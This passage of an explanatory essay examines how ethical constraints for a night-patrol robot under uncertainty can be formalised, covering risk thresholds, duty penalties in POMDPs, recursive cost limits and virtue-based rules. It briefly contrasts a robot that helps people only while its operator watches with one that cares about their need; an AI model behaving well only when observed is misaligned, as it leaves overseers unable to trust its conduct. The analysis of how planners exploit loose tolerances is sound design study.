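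The simplest comparative rule is to minimise the chance of breaking any prohibition, but it works badly at the bench. After one distress report the robot would pass, because passing has a 0.47 chance of breaking a prohibition and the alternative has a 0.53 chance. If the robot could keep looking, it would never leave, because more looks lower the risk and the rule gives no weight to time.

### Three replies

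As Huemer reconstructs the reply, Hawley (2008) denies in *Moral absolutism defended* that the two shootings are independent. On this view, the threshold applies to sequences as well as single acts, so shooting the second skier becomes wrong once the shooter has shot the first. For a robot, this amounts to a risk budget. If the budget is 5 per cent a night, two passes at 2.4 per cent each use nearly all of it, and a third would bring the total to 7 per cent.

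Huemer objects that no large society could then run criminal courts, because even very careful juries will convict some innocent people over millions of trials. Also, if each jury had its own budget, one might convict at 95 per cent certainty while another needed 99 per cent because of an earlier verdict. A patrol robot with a budget would likewise be more careful with the third sleeper than with the first, and its operator could reset the budget by sending out a different robot.

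But the reply works better for robots than for juries. The designers can divide the risk budget evenly in advance, so that everyone gets the same care, and a robot, unlike a jury, can gather more evidence. To keep the total risk over 100 people below 5 per cent, the robot needs four reports of no distress in a row before it passes someone. For 1,000 people it needs six. The requirement grows slowly because each report of no distress divides the odds that the person needs help by 4.5, if the readings are independent.

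In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty: a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch base the threshold on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own risk of being killed while innocent, but no one bears the combined risk, so no one can object to it. Similarly, each of the 100 people on benches faced a risk of 2.4 per cent, and none faced the combined risk of 91 per cent.

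A threshold on the risk to each person permits terrible acts if the risk is spread thinly enough. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities and destroying it. With a threshold of 10 per cent per person, the soldier must destroy the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10 per cent. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes a driver who wants new running shoes and whose trip will release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person somewhere on Earth. The trip is plainly wrong, even though each person's risk is about one in seven billion.

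The bench differs from both cases in a way that helps Aboodi and his co-authors. The people in the cities get nothing in return for their risk. A person lying on a bench bears the risk but also gets the benefit, and so might well prefer a robot that passes by after a reassuring report to one that wakes every sleeper. But this reply fails for someone who sleeps on the same bench every night. If that person's need each night is independent of other nights, the risk of being left in need at least once reaches 91 per cent after 100 nights, and one person bears all of it.

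Tenenbaum argues that moral rules govern kinds of intentional act, and he rejects the assumption that prohibitions apply to probabilities. On his view, a change in risk changes which act a person is performing. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different acts under different rules. A mediocre driver who takes someone home may be more likely to kill him than a hopeless marksman who fires a few shots at him, but only the marksman counts as endangering him.

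Tenenbaum also accepts the conclusion that Smith and Jackson found absurd, that a series of acts can be impermissible even though each act in it is permissible. His example is an office worker who brings a dog to work although a colleague he doesn't know has a severe allergy. The colleague is in danger only if she gets stuck in a lift with the dog, so an occasional ride is permissible. But if the worker becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, an accident is likely eventually. He could have called an accident on a single ride a tragic coincidence, but he can't say that of one that happens after he has brought the dog every day.

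Like the lift operator, the designers of a patrol robot always choose a policy knowing that it will be applied thousands of times. They therefore have to justify the policy and its expected 2.4 people per hundred, as well as each decision. This is a good reason to check a limit over the whole deployment as well as the limit at each bench.

Tenenbaum's account gives a programmer limited help in setting a risk threshold. He thinks the boundary between endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk is vague, and finds it plausible that a tiny difference in risk cannot by itself make a forbidden act permissible. Yet a planner with a threshold of 0.05 allows passing at a risk of 0.0499 and forbids it at 0.0501. Designers can defend the threshold as a workable approximation, but not as the point at which the act becomes wrong.

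Huemer's own solution is to drop absolute prohibitions. If a violation that is sure to happen has a large but finite weight W, a violation with probability p has weight pW, and enough good can outweigh it. In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn suggest keeping more of the absolutist's intuition by capping the total value of trivial goods. If all the time a robot could ever save were worth at most 1, and leaving someone in need had a penalty of 10, no amount of saved time would justify an action that was sure to leave someone in need, but enough could justify a risk below 10 per cent.

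### Right given the facts, right given the evidence

Suppose the robot passes someone after a "no distress" report, and the person turns out to have been ill. In one sense the robot ought to have stopped, and in another it did what it ought to have done. Huemer illustrates the distinction with a man who walks down an office corridor, unaware that a hungry bear is roaming there. The facts give him an objective reason to stay out of the corridor, but he has no subjective reason to do so because nothing in his evidence suggests a bear.

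Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, build a formal logic with three kinds of "ought":

- The objective ought depends on which actions are best given the facts. At the bench, the robot ought to approach if the person needs help and pass if not.
- The subjective ought, in their narrower sense, depends on what the agent knows. One action beats another only if it does so across the situations that the agent cannot rule out. Neither passing nor approaching beats the other in this way, so the robot has no obligation to do either.
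- The belief-based ought depends on expected value. After one distress report, the robot ought to approach.

A planner can be held only to a standard based on its evidence. If a person is ill on one night and asleep on another, and the robot's sensor readings are identical, no policy can meet an objective standard, one based on the true state, on both nights. The principles of Baum and colleagues take the true state as input, so they describe what a well-informed robot would do. A planner can only approximate that behavior.

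This excuses the robot more readily than its designers. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe an anaesthetist who gives a patient a drug that is deadly if taken within eight hours of a meal. The patient's chart wrongly records an empty stomach, and he dies. She caused the death, but they do not hold her culpable, because her false belief was justified. But someone else made the mistake in the chart. The robot relies on its observation model as she relied on the chart, and the designers wrote that model. If they never tested the sensor at night, they may be at fault even if the robot's decisions were right given its computed beliefs.

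The objective standard remains useful for catching errors in the robot's model. If the robot passes 100 people after computing a 2.4 per cent chance that each needs help, and a later check finds that ten of them did, the model is almost certainly wrong.

### When the robot has to look again

Judging a robot by its evidence would be too lenient if it could choose to gather very little. In Tenenbaum's example, a host has a duty to serve vegetarian food to vegetarian guests. A host who loves meat can't escape this duty by avoiding a phone call in which she might learn that her guest is vegetarian. The duty itself requires her to keep inquiring until she knows. Hearing that the guest has lived in Texas all her life makes it likely that she eats meat, but doesn't settle the question. Once the guest has answered, further inquiry is a waste of time.

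Tenenbaum offers this as a reply to the philosopher Holly Smith, who argued that deontologists get implausible results if they derive the duty to gather information from the value of the duties it would help to fulfil. His account needs a point at which the agent counts as knowing, and a belief of 0.024 doesn't by itself show whether the agent has reached it. He allows that this point may depend on the stakes. A llama's owner may know well enough that it doesn't spit to let a child pet it. If he then learns that llama saliva would leave the child in agony for life, he arguably no longer knows it well enough. Similarly, a robot with a harm limit needs stronger evidence when a mistake would be worse.

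The chance constraint and the harm limit both require the robot to look, without any extra rule, whenever its belief falls in the range where it may neither pass nor approach, because looking is the only action left. A planner that minimises expected penalty looks again only when doing so lowers the total expected penalty, including any penalty for looking.

So far looking has carried no penalty, but a person in need has to wait while the robot looks. Suppose each further look adds a penalty d if the person needs help. After one distress report, approaching at once has an expected penalty of 1.06. The robot could instead look once more, approach if it gets a second distress report, and otherwise take one last look before deciding. That plan has an expected penalty of 0.39 + 0.56d, which is lower only if d is below about 1.2, or 12 per cent of the penalty for leaving the person. If the possible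 emergency is a heart attack, the penalty for delay could easily be higher than that, and the robot should approach at once, even though the person is slightly more likely to be asleep than to need help.

Sometimes the robot cannot look again, because its camera has failed or an urgent call takes it elsewhere. Tenenbaum holds that when an agent, through no fault of its own, cannot find out what a duty requires, the duty lapses and related duties may take its place. For example, a host who cannot reach her guest might cook a dish that suits everyone. Similarly, a robot that has to leave the bench could report the person's location to a human guard, which it can do without knowing whether the person is ill or asleep.

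## Duties with penalties and a limit on their neglect

The harm limit at the bench ruled out any single action with an expected harm above 0.5. A patrol involves many actions, and its designers may care more about the total. The duties framework of Svegliato and colleagues limits that total for the whole plan. Unlike a list of forbidden states, it allows the robot to neglect a duty occasionally, with a penalty that depends on the duty.

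### Duties, penalties and a tolerance

The ethical context has three parts:

- a set Δ of duties, such as helping people in need and leaving sleepers in peace;
- a penalty function φ(δ, s), the penalty for neglecting duty δ in state s;
- a tolerance τ, the largest total expected penalty that a policy may incur.

From state s, a policy π has the expected total penalty

J(s) = Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) [ Φ(s′) + J(s′) ]

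where Φ(s′) is the sum of the penalties for all the duties neglected in s′. The moral principle accepts the policy if J, averaged over the possible starting states, is at most τ. Penalties belong to the states that the robot reaches, so a model of the bench needs states such as "person left in need" and "sleeper woken", with the earlier penalties of 10 and 2.

For Ross, only a weightier duty can override a duty, but in this framework the task can too. The simulated car neglects careful driving if it speeds, or if it drives at the speed limit in heavy traffic. It neglects smooth driving if it goes slowly in light traffic. A car that drives at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic neglects neither duty, so the tolerances of 3, 6 and 9 only permit extra speed. With a tolerance of 9, the car uses its allowance on the first road, where it sometimes speeds in light traffic and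 doesn't slow down in heavy traffic.

Designers who want to follow Ross more closely could set the tolerance to the lowest total penalty any policy can achieve. The robot would then neglect a duty only when fulfilling it would lead to at least as large a penalty elsewhere.

### The definition and the program count differently

The formula for J counts every penalty in full, however late it comes, but the constraint in Svegliato and colleagues' linear program multiplies penalties by discounted occupancy measures. When the discount factor is below 1, any penalty after the first step therefore counts for less in the program. The discounted total never exceeds the undiscounted one, so the program accepts every policy that meets the definition and may also accept some that don't.

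With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 that comes twenty steps into a patrol counts as about 1.2. A robot with a tolerance of 3 could plan to abandon two people at that point, because the total penalty is 2.4 in the program, although it is 20 under the definition.

The definition has the opposite fault on a patrol that never ends, because any steady rate of neglect makes J infinite and no tolerance is large enough. A discount factor close to 1 keeps the mismatch small on short trips such as the car's. If the patrol has a fixed length, designers can remove the mismatch by giving the program separate unknowns for each time step, which lets them discount the reward and still count every penalty in full.

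### The same duties when the state is hidden

*Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems under Partial Observability*, by Lu, Svegliato, Nashed, Zilberstein and Russell, extends ethically compliant systems to POMDPs. It also includes a virtue framework and a simulated patrol. Nashed's *Selected Publications* lists the paper under the 2024 robotics conference ICRA.

It follows from the POMDP definitions that the duties framework must now average each penalty over the states that the robot thinks possible:

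C(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Φ(s′)

The expected total penalty then depends on the belief:

J(b) = C(b, π(b)) + Σₒ P(o | b, π(b)) J(b′)

where b′ is the updated belief after observation o. The policy is acceptable if J(b₀) ≤ τ, where b₀ is the belief at the start. At the bench, C gives the same expected penalties as before.

The two duties at the bench conflict only because the robot can't tell which one applies. A robot that could tell would be able to meet a tolerance of zero, but with one sensor reading, any tolerance below 0.38 makes the system unrealizable. The tolerance therefore has to cover mistakes about which duty applies as well as any neglect the designers are willing to permit, and the planner doesn't distinguish between the two.

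Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 per encounter and approaching someone takes five minutes. Approaching everyone the sensor flags uses 0.38, leaving 0.12. A planner that minimises time will use the remaining 0.12 by having the robot walk past 19 per cent of the people flagged, each with a 47 per cent chance of needing help. This saves about ten seconds per encounter.

Better sensors make the problem worse if the tolerance stays the same. A robot with a perfect sensor would never neglect anyone by mistake, so it could use the whole tolerance of 0.5 to save time. It would then walk past half of the people it had correctly identified as needing help. Designers who upgrade a sensor should also lower the tolerance.

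### Why the planner has to approximate

A POMDP with a limit on neglected duties is a constrained POMDP with one cost. Isom, Meyn and Braatz applied dynamic programming to such models in 2008, and Poupart and colleagues applied approximate linear programming in 2015. Both methods compute the policy before the agent starts work. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, note that the dynamic programming methods do not find optimal policies. These methods build a plan from the best plans for its parts, but when the total cost is limited, the best plan for one part depends on how much of the allowance the other parts use.

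The linear program for an MDP has one unknown for each state-action pair, whereas a program over beliefs would need infinitely many. Limiting the number of steps makes the set of reachable beliefs finite, but that set can still be enormous. With γ = 0.9 and penalties of at most 10 per step, a planner can ignore everything after the sixtieth step and misjudge the total discounted penalty by no more than 0.18. But if each step has two possible observations, sixty steps allow more than a billion billion sequences of observations.

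Without a limit on the number of steps, designers can't always find out, even in principle, whether their system is realizable. Madani, Hanks and Condon, in a paper that *Restricted Value Iteration* (2011) cites, proved that no algorithm can decide for every infinite-horizon POMDP whether some policy reaches a given value. Whether some policy keeps the expected penalty within a tolerance is a question of the same kind. With discounting, however, an algorithm can estimate the lowest achievable penalty as precisely as the designers like, which answers the question unless that penalty is almost exactly equal to the tolerance.

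*Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, explains that solving the program for an MDP yields behaviour that is guaranteed to meet the constraints. An approximation may not keep this guarantee. One common approximation plans for a finite set of beliefs and treats every other belief as a mixture of those in the set.

Suppose the robot must act at the bench without a reading, so its belief is 0.1, and the planner keeps only the beliefs 0, 0.5 and 1. The planner represents 0.1 as a mixture of 80 per cent belief 0 and 20 per cent belief 0.5. At belief 0 the robot passes, with no penalty, and at belief 0.5 it approaches, with an expected penalty of 1. The planner therefore predicts a penalty of 0.2, which is within a tolerance of 0.5. But at the robot's actual belief of 0.1, passing 80 per cent of the time and approaching otherwise has an expected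 penalty of 1.16, and no policy can achieve less than 1.0. The prediction would be correct only if the robot were told which of the two beliefs was right before it acted. Adding 0.1 to the planner's set of beliefs removes the error.

Errors like this occur in practice. Ho and colleagues tested a method that plans for a sample of beliefs. In one problem, a rover had to choose between tunnels while keeping its expected cost to at most 1, but the method produced a policy with an average cost of 1.62. On two larger problems, the same method was so cautious that the rover collected no reward.

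A finite-state controller avoids beliefs altogether. It has a fixed number of memory nodes, each with an action and a rule for which node comes next after each observation. A controller for the bench might have two nodes for looking:

- In the first node, the robot looks. If the report is "no distress", it passes. If the report is "distress", it moves to the second node.
- In the second node, the robot looks again. If the report is "distress", it approaches. If the report is "no distress", it returns to the first node.

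The robot never computes a probability, and the first node covers several different beliefs, since a robot that has returned there has more reason for concern than one that has just arrived. But designers can work out the controller's expected penalty exactly. Let x be the probability that the robot passes someone who needs help. It does so if the first report is "no distress", or if it returns to the first node and passes later:

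x = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × x

This gives x ≈ 0.24. A similar equation gives a probability of 0.011 that the robot wakes someone who is resting. The expected penalty is therefore 0.1 × 10 × 0.238 + 0.9 × 2 × 0.011, or about 0.26, which is below the 0.38 for a single look.

The same calculation works for any controller, because a POMDP under a fixed controller is an ordinary chain of random steps. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* shows such a chain with each state labelled with the controller's current belief. Designers can therefore use a rough method to find a controller and an exact one to check whether it meets the tolerance, but they still won't know whether a better controller exists. If no controller of a given size passes, a larger one might, so the failure doesn't prove that the system is unrealizable. The price of morality also becomes an estimate, because an incomplete search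 may account for part of the measured loss.

Lu and colleagues approximate the best compliant policy with a mixed-integer linear program, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, often 0 or 1. A general construction shows why such unknowns are useful when states are hidden. Suppose the robot remembers only its last two reports, and call the content of that memory m. Let μ(s, m, a) be the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s with memory m. The program has unknowns for every state, but the robot can't see the state, so its choice may depend only on m. That condition concerns the ratios of unknowns, which a linear program can't handle. The planner can instead add an unknown x(m, a) that is 1 if the robot takes action a whenever its memory is m, and 0 otherwise:

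μ(s, m, a) ≤ M · x(m, a) for every state s, and Σₐ x(m, a) = 1 for every m

where M is a number at least as large as any possible occupancy. The same x applies in every state, so the plan can't rely on facts that the robot doesn't have. It also rules out random choices. In the example with one reading and a tolerance of 0.5, the robot would have to approach everyone flagged, because walking past all of them would bring the penalty to 1.0.

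This precision takes computing time. Choosing one of three actions for each of twenty possible memories gives about 3.5 billion plans. Solvers can usually discard most of them without examining each one, but in the worst case computing time grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables.

### When the average is acceptable and the case is not

Even an exact solution can let the robot exceed the tolerance, because the limit applies to an average taken before the robot has observed anything. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and the robot's first observation has two equally likely results. A policy may have a total penalty of 0 after one result and 2 after the other, since the average is 1. After the second result, the robot has evidence that its plan will exceed the tolerance, but it continues with that plan even if a slower one would have kept the penalty below 1.

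Ho and colleagues give the example of a rover in a cave. Tunnel A offers a higher reward than tunnel B, but there is a 50 per cent chance that A is rocky, and driving over rocks has a cost of 10. The limit on the expected cost is 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80 per cent of the time. If the sensor reports rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A is 8. If it reports none, the expected cost is 2. The average of 5 is within the limit, so the rover may take tunnel A whatever the sensor reports, even though tunnel B is certain to have no rocks. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

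A robot that sees the state can avoid a similar problem by keeping count, as the patrol robot could with the sleepers it had woken. The robot at the bench may never learn whether the person it passed needed help, so it cannot keep a reliable count. Forbidding it to exceed the limit in any possible case would be as paralysing as the zero-risk reading.

Replanning after each observation can leave the robot worse off. In a simplified version of the cave, the best plan under the average limit has an expected reward of 12. A rover that starts on this plan and replans at every step turns back when it learns of the rocks, and it averaged a reward of only 6.12 in tests. If it had allowed for that change of plan from the start, it would have chosen a different initial plan and earned 10.

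### A limit that holds after every observation

The remedy that Ho and colleagues propose is to apply the limit again at every point that the plan can reach. Let h be the robot's record of actions and observations so far, and W(h) the expected penalty that it has already incurred. Leaving discounting aside, the condition is

W(h) + J(b) ≤ τ for every record h that can occur under the policy

where b is the belief after h. Good luck in one case can then no longer pay for a bad plan in another. In the example with a tolerance of 1, the robot could not plan for a penalty of 2 after the second observation. In the cave, the rover would have to avoid tunnel A after a report of rocks.

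Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets this condition, one of the best such policies makes no random choices. If a policy chooses between two actions at random, each must satisfy the limit by itself, so the robot loses nothing by always taking the better one. They also prove that the best plan made at the start remains the best later, provided the planner tracks the remaining allowance along with the belief.

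At the bench, with a tolerance of 0.5 per encounter and no penalty for looking, the recursive condition becomes the same as the harm limit. Here, a limit on the whole plan and a limit on each action give the same rule, although they seemed to be competing interpretations of a prohibition.

The condition can also be too strict. Suppose the robot has time for only six looks, and the reports alternate between "distress" and "no distress". Its final belief is 0.38, at which neither passing nor approaching is allowed. That sequence occurs only about once in a thousand encounters, but it makes the system unrealizable unless the robot has another option, such as calling a guard. An average limit would allow such a rare case.

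W(h) also depends on what the robot believed when it acted. Passing someone after one report of no distress adds 0.24 to the total. That amount stays the same even if a guard later finds that the person was ill, so the discovery does not make the robot more careful for the rest of the night.

Because Ho and colleagues discount the penalties, a robot that has behaved well for a while is, oddly, allowed to do something much worse than it could have done at the start. The remaining allowance is divided by γ at every step, so with γ = 0.9, an unused allowance of 1 grows to almost 2.9 after ten steps.

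Ho and colleagues compared their planner with several that use only the average limit. The table shows the results for one of these, which computes near-optimal policies for ordinary constrained POMDPs. A run counts as a violation if the agent's accumulated expected costs exceed the limit. In the rock-sampling problems, a rover has to find out which rocks are worth collecting.

| Problem | Reward, average limit | Runs with a violation, average limit | Reward, recursive limit |
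|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 |
| Tiger problem with a cost limit | −1.69 | 75% | −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, 4 rocks | 10.43 | 51% | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, 7 rocks | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, 8 rocks | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 |
| Tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 |

The recursive planner had no violations in any of the problems, as its design should ensure. The planner with the average limit, which wasn't trying to meet the same condition, had violations in about a third to three quarters of runs. In the tunnel problem, the rover drove into the riskier tunnel 51 per cent of the time even after it had observed rocks there. The recursive limit reduced the reward by less than 2 per cent in one problem and by more than a third in three others. Some of that loss may come from the search, since each planner had only five minutes to compute a policy.

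The recursive planner is also approximate, but it keeps an upper bound on the expected penalty and accepts a policy only if that bound is within the allowance. If the planner finishes and the model is correct, the policy will meet the limit. However, it may never finish, and it scales less well than planners without this constraint because it must treat the same belief as a separate case for each remaining allowance.

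The method also handles only one cost. That is enough for the duties framework of Svegliato and colleagues, which adds all the penalties together, but not for designers who want a separate limit for each duty, so that a robot can't use the allowance for waking sleepers to abandon someone who is ill. Ho and colleagues leave the case of several costs to later work.

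## Virtue as imitation of an exemplar and as a mean between extremes

To list forbidden states or set a limit on neglected duties, someone must write down what is wrong, and often how wrong it is. Many people who behave well couldn't do that. An experienced night guard, for example, may know how to treat a stranger on a bench without being able to state the rule. Virtue ethics takes the conduct of such people as the standard.

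Engineers have turned virtue into a constraint in two ways. In 2021, Svegliato and colleagues required the robot to act as a moral exemplar had acted. Lu and colleagues later developed a framework for POMDPs that uses Aristotle's doctrine that a virtue lies between a deficiency and an excess.

### Copying an exemplar

The ethical context is a set M of moral trajectories. Each trajectory records the states that an exemplar met and the action that the exemplar took in each one. An alignment function α checks an action against these records:

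α(s, a) is true if at least one trajectory in M contains action a taken in state s

The moral principle accepts a policy π if α(s, π(s)) is true for every state s. In the linear program this becomes

μ(s, a) ≤ [α(s, a)] for every state s and action a

where the bracket is 1 if α is true and 0 if it is false. An action that no exemplar took in a state gets an occupancy of zero, just like an action that could lead to a forbidden state. Svegliato and colleagues point out the natural link with learning from demonstration, in which a human expert shows a robot what to do.

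The 1 in this condition is a problem because occupancy measures can exceed 1. Suppose a car drives along three roads, taking three steps on each, and then stays at its goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action "stay" at the goal has an occupancy of 0.9⁹ / 0.1, or about 3.9. The program as printed would therefore reject the plan even if every exemplar had parked there. Replacing the 1 with 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible occupancy, solves this.

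The order of an exemplar's actions can also get lost. Suppose a guard finds someone ill on the bench, radios for an ambulance and then walks on to open the gate for it. If the state doesn't record whether anyone has called for help, the guard takes both actions in the same state. A robot may then walk on without radioing, and its action still matches the guard's trajectory.

### States that no exemplar met

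Under a strict reading, the principle makes the system unrealizable if even one state is missing from the trajectories, including a state the robot would never reach. The linear program is less strict, but it requires zero occupancy in any state where no exemplar acted, so the robot may not take any action that could lead there. For example, if nobody recorded a guard in the rain, and rain could start at any time, the robot has no acceptable patrol.

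Gaps are hard to avoid. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether the gate is open, give about a million states. A guard who saw 500 new states every night would need almost six years to see them all.

Demonstrations by good exemplars will lack some states because, as the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse acknowledges, a virtuous person would never get into certain situations. A robot that has just driven into someone's legs needs a policy for what to do next, but a careful guard may never have had to make amends for such a collision.

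Svegliato and colleagues explain virtue ethics as doing what a virtuous person does in a "similar situation", but their formula requires the same state. A measure of similarity would extend the virtuous person's example to many states it doesn't cover, but choosing that measure is a moral decision. For example, a person lying on a bench in July and a person lying on the same bench in January differ in only one feature out of twenty, yet the person in January may need help because of the cold.

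With partial observability, the robot has to match beliefs instead of states, so exact matches become even rarer. A recording made at a belief of 0.47 gives no guidance at 0.38 without a rule for which beliefs are close enough.

### Why more exemplars cost the car more

In the driving simulations, adding proactive exemplars to cautious ones raised the price of morality on all three routes. The increase is unexpected, because under the formula a new trajectory can only add permitted actions, but Svegliato and colleagues do not comment on it.

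On one trip, the unrestricted car takes three roads, ending on a highway, while the car with both sets of exemplars takes five roads and stays off the highway. Yet the formula should have allowed the highway, because the cautious exemplars drove on every kind of road.

A list of states and actions can't show that a driver is avoiding something, because a driver who avoids the highway on principle leaves the same record as one who had no reason to use it. To rule out the highway, the planner must have discarded the trajectories that used it and kept only those that were both cautious and proactive. That would be the intersection of the two sets, although Svegliato and colleagues write it as their union. This reading would explain the numbers, since a smaller set of exemplars permits fewer actions.

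This matters when collecting demonstrations, because the formula as written permits any action that at least one exemplar took in a given state. If one guard in a thousand once hurried past a person on a bench because a building was on fire, and the state doesn't include the fire, the robot is always permitted to pass. Designers could instead permit an action only if most of the exemplars who met that state took it. That would protect against the occasional lapse, but it would also exclude an unusually kind act that only one guard thought of.

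### Exemplars who know more than the robot

A human guard sees things that the robot's sensor misses. He may recognise a regular who always naps there, or notice that someone's lips are blue. Suppose an ideal guard can always tell who needs help, and approaches exactly those people. Over 100 encounters, his actions would compare with the robot's reports as follows.

| Robot's report | Encounters | Guard approaches | Guard passes |
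|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| No distress | 83 | 2 | 81 |

The guard's record is perfect, but it does not constrain the robot. After a distress report, the robot's belief is 0.47, and at that belief the guard approached some people and passed others, so both actions match the exemplar. The same is true after a report of no distress. A planner that minimizes time will therefore have the robot pass all 100 people, including the ten who need help.

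Copying the guard's frequencies works a little better. The robot would approach 47 per cent of the people its sensor flagged and 2.4 per cent of the others, making ten approaches in all, the same number as the guard. But it would reach only about four of the ten people in need and disturb about six sleepers. With the earlier penalties, the average penalty would be 0.74 per encounter, almost twice the 0.38 for approaching everyone the sensor flags.

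An exemplar with perfect knowledge also never needs the actions that help a robot cope with poor knowledge. The guard doesn't look twice, so under the formula the robot may not either. Robert Johnson raised a similar objection to virtue ethics itself in *Virtue and Right* (2003). He imagines a habitual liar who tries to reform by writing down every lie he tells. This seems right for him, although an honest person would never do it.

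Designers can avoid the problem by choosing exemplars who share the robot's limits. For example, a guard could operate the robot remotely, seeing only its sensor's output. A conscientious guard would look again when unsure and approach when the risk was too high, and the robot could copy both behaviors.

### The same act for a different reason

Aristotle distinguished doing what a just person does from doing it as a just person does it. The second requires the agent to know what it is doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character. A table of states and actions records none of this. Mendieta and Wagner (2024) argue in *The Aristotelian Robot* that morality involves feeling before it engages reason. If they are right, a guard's concern for the person on the bench is part of what makes him an exemplar, and the robot copies only the behavior that results from it.

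Even if the person on the bench needs only help, and not a helper with good motives, a robot's reasons matter because they determine what it will do in new circumstances. Suppose one robot approaches because it gives weight to the person's need, and another approaches because its operator is watching. They behave identically while the operator is there, but only the first still has its reason to approach after the operator leaves.

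Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, treat a virtue as a stable disposition of the whole policy. They propose testing for it by changing the agent's incentives or its partners and measuring whether the good behaviour persists. They criticise rules and constraints for producing compliance but not lasting habits. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

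One of the methods they favour is affinity-based reinforcement learning, which pulls the agent towards a virtuous model policy π₀ while it learns. The agent maximises

J = E[R] − λL

where E[R] is the expected reward, L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of π₀, and λ sets the strength of the pull. In a role-playing environment inspired by the video game *Papers, Please*, agents chose the honest action more often as λ increased, at every probability of arrest that the researchers tried. Ghasemi and Crowley note that this was a highly simplified setting with a single agent.

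Suppose that approaching the bench takes five minutes and that π₀ always approaches after a distress report. If the robot approaches with probability p, it maximises −5p − λ(1 − p)², so its best choice is p = 1 − 5/(2λ) when λ is at least 2.5. With λ = 25, the robot approaches 90 per cent of the people flagged. Its behaviour changes gradually with λ, whereas in the library example a small change in the penalty could switch the robot from one path to the other.

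However, this robot does badly on the test that Ghasemi and Crowley propose. If time becomes twice as valuable, the best choice falls to 1 − 10/(2λ), and the robot approaches only 80 per cent of the time. A hard constraint does better here because the exemplar formula permits the same actions however much the reward for speed increases, so a robot that had to approach before still has to. The constraint fails on the other part of the test, when the context changes and the robot reaches states that no exemplar encountered. A pull towards a model policy at least gives the robot an action to take in those states, provided the model covers them.

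Ghasemi and Crowley don't expect the model to be a perfect moral agent. It could come from human demonstrations, a selected dataset or a simple program that only avoids clearly harmful actions, and the agent would refine its conduct through interaction with others. They also ask whether such methods can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single reward, and suggest that this may be a limitation of standard reinforcement learning. Affinity-based learning doesn't avoid it, because λ sets the trade-off between virtue and the task.

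### Between too little and too much

For Aristotle, courage lies between cowardice and rashness, and generosity between stinginess and waste. Lu and colleagues apply this idea to a robot that cannot see the state, by requiring its conduct to lie between a deficiency and an excess. The following formula is a reconstruction from Aristotle's doctrine and the definition of a POMDP, and theirs may differ in detail:

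Lᵢ ≤ E[ Σₜ fᵢ(bₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ Uᵢ for every virtue i

The function fᵢ measures how much an action displays virtue i under the robot's current belief. Conduct is deficient below Lᵢ and excessive above Uᵢ. For attentiveness to people on benches, f could be 1 when the robot approaches someone and 0 otherwise. Limits of 12 and 25 approaches per 100 encounters would then rule out a robot that ignores nearly everyone or approaches nearly everyone.

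The next table compares four policies over 100 encounters, ten of them with people who need help.

| Policy | Approaches | People in need reached | Sleepers disturbed | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Approach 17 people at random | 17 | 1.7 | 15.3 | 1.14 |
| Approach after a distress report | 17 | 8 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Approach everyone | 100 | 10 | 90 | 1.80 |

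Both policies that make 17 approaches are well within the limits. One reaches eight of the ten people in need, while the other reaches fewer than two, disturbs 15 sleepers and does worse overall than a robot that never stops for anyone.

Nothing makes a planner choose the better of the two unless the task happens to favour it, and the task may favour something worse. Suppose an approach takes 5 minutes if the person is resting and 20 if the person needs help. An approach then takes about 12 minutes on average after a distress report and about 5 after a report of no distress. The quickest way to make the required 12 approaches is to choose people reported as not in distress. The robot would then reach an average of 0.3 people in need per 100 encounters, but its attentiveness would still count as neither deficient nor excessive.

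Aristotle held that virtue consists in feeling and acting at the right time, towards the right people, for the right reason and in the right way, rather than in a moderate quantity of something. He also thought that the mean depends on the person and the situation. Even if ten pounds of food is too much and two is too little, six would be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner.

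*Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) uses the traditional term "practical wisdom" for knowing how far to exhibit a virtue in a given situation. The paper proposes training agents with individual virtues and combining them in proportions that may vary over time, because people are not always equally brave or honourable.

Fixed limits can't vary like this. On a freezing night, the proportion of people on benches who need help might rise from 10 to 30 per cent. The sensor would then flag 31 people in every 100, each with a 77 per cent chance of needing help. A robot limited to 25 approaches would have to walk past six of those people.

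### Limits that depend on the belief

Since f can depend on the belief, designers could set separate limits for different beliefs. For example, they could require the robot to approach at least 95 per cent of the people for whom its belief is above 1/6 and at most 5 per cent of the rest. These limits would rule out both approaching 17 people at random and choosing people who seem fine. On the freezing night, the robot would stop for nearly everyone its sensor flagged.

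Such limits capture acting towards the right person as far as the robot's evidence allows, although 9 of the 17 people flagged on an ordinary night would still be asleep. Acting at the right time is harder to capture, because a belief of 0.47 can come from a single distress report or from a long series of mixed ones, and the person may have waited much longer in the second case. Designers could add the waiting time to the state and limit it too. They could also cover the right way of acting with separate actions for approaching quietly and approaching with a bright light. But limits on what the robot does can't express the right reason for doing it.

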